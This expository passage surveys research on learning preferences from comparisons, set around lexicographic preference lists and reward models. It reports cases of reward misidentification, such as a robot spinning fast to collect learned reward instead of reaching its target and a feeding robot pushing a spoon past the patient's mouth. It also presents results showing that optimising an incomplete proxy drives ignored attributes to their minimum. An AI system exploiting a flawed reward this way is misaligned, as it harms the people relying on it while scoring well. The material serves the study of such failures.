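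The shopper could also give a reason. In a lexicographic list, the true reason for a choice is the deciding attribute, which must come above every other attribute on which the two options differ. "Because it's safer" therefore puts safety above the logo. Below safety, the logo can no longer reverse a true preference, though the reason doesn't prove that the logo is irrelevant. A reason doesn't help place attributes that never varied in training, such as the cable in the first shop, because their position in the list couldn't have affected the choice.

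The third possibility is outside knowledge, for example that the colour of a logo does not affect how a heater works.

The percentages above are exact for lexicographic lists. The point about attributes that always agree applies to any learning method, because the examples fit both explanations equally well. The experiments below use neural networks, which can give an attribute a little weight instead of a fixed place in an order, so their results are evidence about trees only by analogy.

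### Rewards that pass the test and fail in use

Causal confusion is a model's reliance on something that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always on the right, so AI agents could mistake running right for the goal, which was to get the coin.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did an early systematic study of this problem in rewards learned from comparisons, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward and generated 52,326 comparisons for each. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from the comparisons, then trained the robot to maximise that reward. As a baseline, they also trained robots on the true reward.

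| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed is not part of the true reward, but it was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, so the network learned to reward speed slightly. The robot spun much faster than in any training example and so collected a large learned reward without reaching the target. Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved the robot's performance, and each one left in made it worse.

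Removing irrelevant features did not help in the feeding task, because the network had learned a wrong rule for a relevant one. It received the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is positive on one side of the mouth and negative on the other. In nearly all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so the network learned that a lower number is always better. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the patient's head.

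Lexicographic lists respond differently to optimisation. Their attributes have a fixed set of values, so an irrelevant one can't gain influence by becoming extreme. When choosing from ten random heaters from the marketplace, the list that ranks logo, cable and base above safety selects a safe one about 65% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a list with safety on top. With 100 heaters, the first list selects a safe one 99.8% of the time, because some heater probably has the preferred value of all four attributes. A larger choice therefore makes this list safer, but only if the attributes vary independently. If only unsafe heaters have the preferred logo, the list selects an unsafe one however many heaters there are.

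Features rarely agree perfectly, but a strong correlation between them can also mislead a model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, trained reward models on AI answers already scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new answers with the same correlation as the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On answers where the correlation was negative, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The two scores have a correlation of 0.63 in the full data set.

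Both features matter in that experiment, so it doesn't test irrelevant attributes. It does show that a model can do well on ordinary held-out data even when it separates two features poorly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem that unlimited data would solve, since the features were never perfectly correlated.

The correlation can also come from who supplies the examples. In a second experiment, one group of simulated users judged answers by helpfulness and another by harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models tested had below 55% accuracy on the opposite pairings of group and prompt. Accuracy on these pairings improved as more of them were included in the training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend designing comparisons to vary particular features, instead of passively collecting users' choices.

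### Deep values and surface features

The safety and logo problem also arises when a language model infers what a user values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant could conclude either that the patient values explanations or that they want a family doctor.

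The benchmark is designed to create such coincidences. Each case pairs two values, such as avoiding harm and correcting past errors, with two surface features, such as formal and informal language. For instance, the examples might show a user who always chooses the formal option that avoids harm over the informal one that corrects errors. The test question swaps the surface features, so the model must predict whether the user would follow the value or the surface feature. The score is the share of answers that follow the value. A lexicographic tree with the value at the root would score 1, and one with the surface feature at the root would score 0.

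Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine language models on 12,000 questions each. The average score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. Showing the models more examples, up to 40, made almost no difference, as we should expect, since every additional example contains the same coincidence.

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because they often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options represented, so the main difficulty seems to be recognising the value in the user's choices.

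A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, because a user who always picks the formal option may care about formality. The examples can't show whether this is so, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based answer is not always the reasonable one. The benchmark measures which explanation a model favours when both fit. The researchers tested only what models infer from examples in a prompt, not what they learn in training. The nine models include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well behind the best available, so current models may score differently.

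### Learning from reasons

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested whether giving reasons for preferences can help a model separate features that always occur together. In their main experiment, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour, and the reason given for every preference was that the cube was larger. The researchers then swapped the colours.

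Their method turns the reason into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It splits the representation of each robot movement into a part that points in the same direction as this vector and a part unrelated to the reason. Training pushes the first part to explain the preference. One version also pushes the unrelated parts of the two movements to have equal rewards. A looser version only encourages the rewards of the unrelated parts to differ less than those of the related parts.

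The table gives accuracy after the swap for models that learned two tasks together. The last column shows the better of the two versions. The last two rows come from a second experiment, in which background colour was the misleading feature.

| Test | Comparisons only | Comparisons and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the larger cube | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Placing the larger cube | 82.0% | 94.0% |
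| Picking up the larger cube, from camera images | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Pushing an object, backgrounds swapped | 36.7% | 79.3% |
| Pushing an object around a wall, backgrounds swapped | 22.7% | 90.0% |

Scores far below 50% mean that the model mostly followed the colour. Increasing comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task raised accuracy on the first test to 91.3% with reasons, but produced only small gains without them. Reasons for a quarter of the comparisons were enough to reach 78.3%.

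How the model uses the reasons also matters. A simpler method that treated them as an extra prediction task reached only 62.0% on the first test. Reasons also don't help on every task. When the models learned four tasks together, the model without reasons did better at pulling the larger cube, with 90.7% against 86.7%.

A program generated all the reasons in these experiments, and each reason named a feature that contributed to the preference. People may give vague reasons or misjudge why they chose something. In a lexicographic list, a wrong reason could put an irrelevant attribute above the one that matters.

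### Asking about the right attributes

A program can also look for the comparisons that it lacks. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns to carry objects such as a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. It starts with a few demonstrations, but the demonstrator has neglected one or two of the features that matter, such as the distance to the person. The robot's reward is a weighted sum, and the method treats three kinds of feature differently:

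- For features that the demonstrations cover well, it keeps the weights learned from them.
- For neglected features, it discards the learned weights and starts again without assumptions.
- For irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, it pulls the weights towards zero.

To find the irrelevant features, the method describes the task to the language model GPT-5.2 and asks ten times whether each feature matters. A feature counts as irrelevant if most of the answers are no, and more no answers make the pull towards zero stronger. The robot then asks the person to choose between two movements at a time, using the pairs that should reduce its uncertainty the most. These pairs differ mainly in the neglected features.

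In simulation, the researchers scored each method by the true reward of the movements it ranked highest. Their method scored 13.0% higher than standard question selection after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain in any set-up was 30.8%, after four questions. A version that only reduced the weights of irrelevant features also beat the standard method, but by less. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding misleading conclusions about relevant features.

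The language model may label a relevant feature irrelevant, because the prompt tells it to use that label whenever a feature's importance is unclear. The method limits the harm by penalising the feature's weight instead of fixing it at zero, so later answers can still raise it. Similarly, moving a doubtful attribute to the bottom of a list instead of deleting it means it can still be moved up later.

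In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues also found that better questions improved the learned reward, as did a sentence telling people which feature to focus on. However, they gave the robot the correct list of neglected and irrelevant features, so the study did not test the language model's judgements.

In the simulations with one neglected feature, the extra sentence helped at first, but results later got worse. Answers about a single feature show how to treat it but not how to balance it against the others. The same limit applies to trees.

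### When preferences are nearly certain

Some models are fragile even without an irrelevant attribute. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) studies the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers commonly use to learn rewards from comparisons. The model gives each option a score and calculates the probability of a preference from the difference between two scores. The odds that A beats B therefore equal the odds that A beats C times the odds that C beats B.

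Suppose A and B are safe heaters and C is an unsafe one. People prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time, but nobody has compared A with B. The odds are 99 to 1 for A over C and 2 to 98 for C over B, which makes about 2 to 1 for A over B, or 67%. A small error in the first figure changes this prediction a great deal:

| Learned probability that A beats C | Predicted probability that A beats B |
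|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

The paper reports 96% for the last case, but its formula gives 99.5%. If people were evenly split between B and C, a one-percentage-point error in the first figure would change the prediction by only one point. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that in any model of this general type, the prediction's sensitivity to such errors can become arbitrarily large as preferences approach certainty. They also showed that learning from rankings of three or more options reduces this sensitivity.

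To test this on a language model, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the training data, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second was preferred to the third, and never included a comparison between the first and the third. Small changes in the data could move the model's preference on the missing comparison from near 0% to near 100%. Some of these jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, which they tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

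This result does not directly apply to lexicographic trees, which have no probabilities. If safety comes first in the list and A and B are both safe, the comparison moves to the next attribute, however strongly people prefer either of them to C.

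## When does leaving out attributes do harm?

An attribute can matter most to a person and still have no effect on the examples. Suppose every heater in a shop has a cut-off that turns it off when it overheats. A shopper cares first about the cut-off, then price, then noise. They compare only heaters that have the cut-off, so a list of price, then noise, orders every example correctly. A node for the cut-off would decide no examples, so any penalty on model size removes it.

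Leaving out the cut-off does no harm inside the shop, but it does in an online marketplace where half of the heaters lack one. If the three attributes vary independently and both values of each are equally common, half of all pairs contain one heater with a cut-off and one without. The shopper would always choose the heater with the cut-off, but the learned list gets 37.5% of these pairs right, gets 37.5% wrong, and ties the rest. If cut-offs raise the price so that every heater with one is expensive and every heater without one is cheap, the list gets all of these pairs wrong.

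Keeping the cut-off in the list would not have solved this, because the examples don't show where to put it or which value is better. If the program chose both at random, it would get half of the pairs that differ only in the cut-off right on average. But the short list ties the heaters in these pairs, which hides the fact that nobody has asked the shopper about them. A program could make this clear by listing the attributes that never varied in its examples.

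A program may also drop a relevant attribute that rarely varies in the examples. Suppose that three of 1,000 comparisons involve an old heater without a cut-off, and each time the shopper picks a more expensive heater that has one. A greedy program that counts correct answers puts price at the root, because price decides hundreds of examples correctly. Price also decides those three, wrongly, which leaves no undecided examples involving the cut-off, so the program drops it. The resulting list still fits 99.7% of the examples. A program that picked the attribute with the fewest mistakes would put the cut-off first, but it would do the same for an irrelevant attribute that varied only three times and happened to favor the chosen heater each time.

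### Lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studied the same problem in hand-written rewards. In its example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the engineer's reward is no evidence about how the robot should treat lava.

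Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. Rewards that would have led to equally good behaviour in training count as equally likely. The robot samples some of these possible rewards and plans a route that does well even when each square is scored by the sampled reward that rates it lowest. On test maps with 5% lava, it entered lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

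This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), the robot asks a person about each new group of environments it meets and plans cautiously until it has learned the reward.

To be cautious, the robot must also be able to detect the difference. In a harder version of the test, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements per square. The method still worked well when the reward used those measurements directly. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. Similarly, if a catalogue doesn't record which heaters have a cut-off, using it cautiously can't protect the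 shopper.

### Optimising an incomplete model

So far the options have been fixed, but the harm can be greater when someone designs them to score well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed this with the following model:

- The world has L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with each of them.
- The attributes share limited resources. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute.
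- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- An AI system maximises a proxy that rises with J of the attributes and ignores the others, where J is less than L.

If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy must be at its lowest value there. Otherwise the system could score higher by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

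One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

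| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility rises at first, so the proxy would look good in early results. True utility then falls below its starting point while the proxy keeps improving.

The loss in this example is small, because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation pushes true utility below any level we choose. The first is that, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it infeasible or undesirable. The second is that at least one ignored attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, the loss occurs for every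 incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation that fully maximises it. If the first condition fails, some incomplete proxy can reach its maximum without such a loss.

Diminishing returns are the typical reason the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as the attribute grows. This assumes that utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, and that raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

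Preference trees have finitely many outcomes, so the loss can't be unlimited, but it can be large. Suppose a manufacturer designs a heater to come first in a learned list, and can afford the preferred value of every attribute on the list only by leaving out the one attribute that the list lacks. If that attribute belongs at level i of the shopper's true list of n binary attributes, the rank formula puts the heater at 1 + 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. With 20 attributes, the heater's true rank would be as follows:

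| True level of the missing attribute | True rank of the heater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 524,289 |
| 10 | 1,025 |
| 20 | 2 |

Even under strong optimisation, omitting the least important attribute costs one place, while omitting the most important one costs half of the ranking.

The theorem assumes that the person values every attribute in the model, so it gives no reason to keep irrelevant ones. If the shopper doesn't care about the colour of the logo, she loses nothing when the manufacturer picks the cheapest colour. The same reasoning favours removing the logo from the model, because a model that rewards it encourages the manufacturer to spend money on it that could have paid for a cut-off.

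But an attribute that is safe to ignore at first may not stay that way. At the start of the recommender example, the sensitivities are 1/2 for revenue and quality and 1/14 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy directs resources to the right attributes. Midway, all four sensitivities are 1/10. From then on, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good. This happens because optimisation has made the ignored attributes scarce, even though the person's values haven't changed.

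One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the system to hold the ignored attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This requires knowing which attributes to hold constant, and it can block improvement altogether. With diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and quality cannot rise above their starting total of 2.

The other remedy is for the person to regularly update the proxy to contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This guarantees improvement near the current state, as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. Combining the two remedies can reach the best state. In the example, the system could first trade diversity for revenue with the other two attributes fixed, then trade well-being for quality, reaching a true utility of 20.

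### Trade-offs that a list can't make

A lexicographic list can also do harm when it contains every relevant attribute, because it permits no trade-offs. Suppose a flat-hunter gives each flat 3 points for a central location and 1 point for each of ten possible extras. They would give up the central location for four more extras, but a list with location at the top always ranks the central flat higher.

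This hardly matters if all the attributes vary independently, because the extras then outweigh location in only 5.8% of the pairs of flats where location differs. It matters more in real markets, where flats at the same rent tend to offer either a good location or many extras. In the extreme case, the list picks a central flat with no extras, which the flat-hunter values at 3 points, over an outer flat with all ten extras, which the flat-hunter values at 10.

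Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI assistant ranks possible answers first by expected harm and then by usefulness. If it estimates the chance of harm at 0.0100% for one answer and 0.0101% for another, it must choose the first, however much more useful the second is. Two such estimates are almost never exactly equal, so including usefulness in the model has almost the same effect as leaving it out.

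One reply is to make the top priorities yes-or-no conditions on the next action, such as whether a person has approved it. Many actions then tie, and the lower priorities decide between them. This works only if it is certain whether the condition holds. If the system has to compare a 99.99% chance of approval with a 99.98% chance, the actions no longer tie and the lower priorities again have no effect.

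### Tolerance thresholds

Another reply is to ignore small differences. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn several reward functions in order of priority, each with a tolerance ε. The probability that option x is significantly better than option y on reward r is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(r(x) − r(y) − ε))),

where a larger α means more consistent choices. This probability exceeds one half only if the difference in reward is greater than ε. If neither option is significantly better, the next reward decides.

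They applied the method to about 2.45 million preferences implied by how donated livers were allocated in the United States in 2019. The model could use each patient's need, based on how long they would survive without a transplant, and benefit, the extra days a transplant would give them. It learned a first reward based almost entirely on need and a second based almost entirely on benefit. Differences in need of less than 60 days trade off against benefit at a nearly constant rate, but no benefit can make up for a difference of more than 65 days. A single weighted reward learned from the same data trades one day of need for about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference in need.

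The first description fits actual practice better, since hospitals receive offers according to how sick their patients are and may then decline an organ and wait for a better match. But it describes how the allocation system works, which may differ from what doctors or patients think is right.

In a simulation of cancer treatment, the two-level model predicted 92.4% of new preferences correctly, compared with 89.1% for a single reward. A two-level rule had generated those preferences, so the two-level model was expected to have some advantage.

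Tolerance has a price, because it can produce cycles. Suppose a flat-hunter ignores differences in commuting time of up to 10 minutes and then prefers the larger flat:

| Flat | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|
| X | 36 minutes | large |
| Y | 30 minutes | medium |
| Z | 24 minutes | small |

Flat X beats flat Y on size and Y beats flat Z on size, but Z beats X because its commute is 12 minutes shorter, so no flat is best. Hüyük and colleagues give three options with the same structure. (They report a probability above one half for each preference in the cycle, but their formula gives 0.48 for two of them, which is still more than the 0.42 for the reverse.) Fixed bands avoid cycles, but they treat commutes of 29 and 31 minutes as different if the boundary is at 30, and commutes of 21 and 29 minutes as equal.

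Hüyük and colleagues also argue that a few criteria are usually enough, because a lower criterion counts only if all the higher ones tie. But a wider tolerance makes ties more common, so the lower criteria determine the choice more often and leaving them out is riskier.

### Weighted values

A weighted sum permits trade-offs of any size. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use one to represent moral values in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses comparisons and demonstrations to learn how well different behaviour accords with each value, and how much weight each person or software agent gives to the values. They tested it in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the route simulation, correlations between the values made the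 weights harder to learn.

Weighting the attributes resolves the objection about small gains, but it also means that enough small gains can justify any harm, which people who put safety first want to rule out. Grouping attributes in one node is a compromise because it allows trade-offs within the group but none with the attributes below it.

Weights don't make up for missing attributes either. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start from a fixed set of values for each setting, so their method can't give weight to a value outside that set. The theorem about incomplete proxies also applies to weighted sums.

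### Abstaining when models disagree

When the examples don't show whether an attribute matters, a program can withhold predictions that depend on it. The method of Gilbert and colleagues, which combines all the simplest models that fit the examples, does this. They also proved that removing terms from a model that still fits the data can add predictions but never withdraw any. Deleting an attribute can therefore lead such a model to make more predictions, even when the deletion isn't justified.

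The test of the method used simulated people who sorted up to 25 options, each with five attributes, into ranked categories. The method made fewer predictions than two standard methods, but a larger share of its predictions were right. This advantage was greatest when the attributes interacted strongly and the method had learned from all 25 options. When it had learned from only a few, it made too few predictions for the results to be reliable.

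But this form of caution doesn't protect the shopper in the first example. The search explains a choice using only attributes that one option has and the other lacks. The heaters in the shop don't differ in whether they have a cut-off, so the cut-off appears in none of the simplest models. These models all rank a cheap heater without a cut-off above an expensive one with it, so the method predicts this preference without indicating any uncertainty.

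### Showing the person the model

A person who sees a learned list may notice its mistakes. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* describes a web program in which the user chooses between pairs of cars. The program learns a tree from these choices and displays it for correction. In one example, the user says that the purchase price should matter more than the number of seats, and that they prefer a medium price to a low one. The program learns a new tree with these corrections as fixed constraints, and the process repeats until the user is satisfied.

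This suits lexicographic trees, because a person can read an order of importance more easily than a table of weights. But the display is a weak check on omissions. It shows only the top few levels of the tree, and the prototype lets users correct the order of attributes and the order of their values. Users could approve a list without noticing that the cut-off is missing. Showing the deleted attributes next to the tree, and marking those that never varied as untested, would make such mistakes easier to spot. The paper left a study with real users to future work, so it provides no evidence on how often people catch errors.

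### Asking about what never varied

The program can also place the cut-off by asking the shopper to make one choice, between an expensive, noisy heater with a cut-off and a cheap, quiet one without it. If the shopper picks the first, the cut-off must rank above both price and noise.

A program can test many attributes with few questions. Suppose ten attributes never varied in the shop, the usual value of each is at least as good as the alternative, and at most one of them matters more than price. The program first asks the shopper to choose between an expensive heater that has all ten usual values and a cheap one that has none of them. If the shopper picks the cheap one, none of the ten matters more than price. Otherwise, the halving search described earlier finds the one that does in at most four more questions.

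A program that asks only what it needs for the current choice will never ask these questions, because it can find the best heater in the shop without learning anything about cut-offs. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a guarantee of choosing nearly the best option from one set generally doesn't hold for another set.

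An AI agent can leave alone whatever it doesn't understand until it has asked the user about it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, propose that an agent should change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. It chooses questions about the other features to minimize its worst possible regret. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they consider an agent that has no plan it knows to be safe. This agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

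A recommender could follow a similar rule by suggesting only heaters that match the shop's on every attribute that was the same for all of them. It would never suggest a heater without a cut-off, but it would also exclude a new design with a better safety feature until someone asked the shopper about it.

### People who use different attributes

When a model serves several people, an attribute that one person ignores may be the one that another cares about most. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* looks for statements that people with conflicting preferences could still accept. A middle ground is a set of statements that meets five requirements:

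- It is consistent, but not so weak that every possible model satisfies it.
- If everyone's statements are compatible, it is equivalent to all of them together.
- None of its statements contradicts any single statement that someone made.
- Each of its statements follows from what at least one person said.
- No stronger set meets the other four requirements.

The paper's example is a car accident in which only one of two groups can survive. One person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another person prefers the opposite. They might both accept that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children. This follows from the first person's choice, which only makes sense if children come before both adults and dogs. The second person could also accept it if they made their choice because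 of the dogs, which they may have done.

There can be more than one middle ground. Suppose one flat-hunter prefers a lift to a balcony and parking to a garden, and another has the opposite preferences. One middle ground ranks a flat with a lift and parking above a flat with a balcony and a garden, and another ranks them the other way round. Each matches one person's view of the combination, so the definition alone does not settle the disagreement.

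For lexicographic models, a program can quickly check whether a middle ground exists, because it only has to test two statements per attribute, or 40 for 20 attributes. But if several attributes can share a level of importance, even deciding whether three statements are consistent is NP-complete.

Sometimes no compromise is possible. Suppose one flat-hunter cares only about having a lift and says that a flat with just a lift is at least as good as one with a lift and a balcony. Another cares only about having a balcony and says that a flat with just a balcony is at least as good as one with both. Anything that follows from one person's statement contradicts the other person's statement, unless it is true in every model.

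Yet both people would be happy with a flat that has a lift and a balcony. The definition excludes this shared preference because the preference holds in every model where adding an extra never makes a flat worse. A joint model that tests both attributes would find that flat. A program that kept only the attributes both people use would drop both attributes and rank all flats equally.
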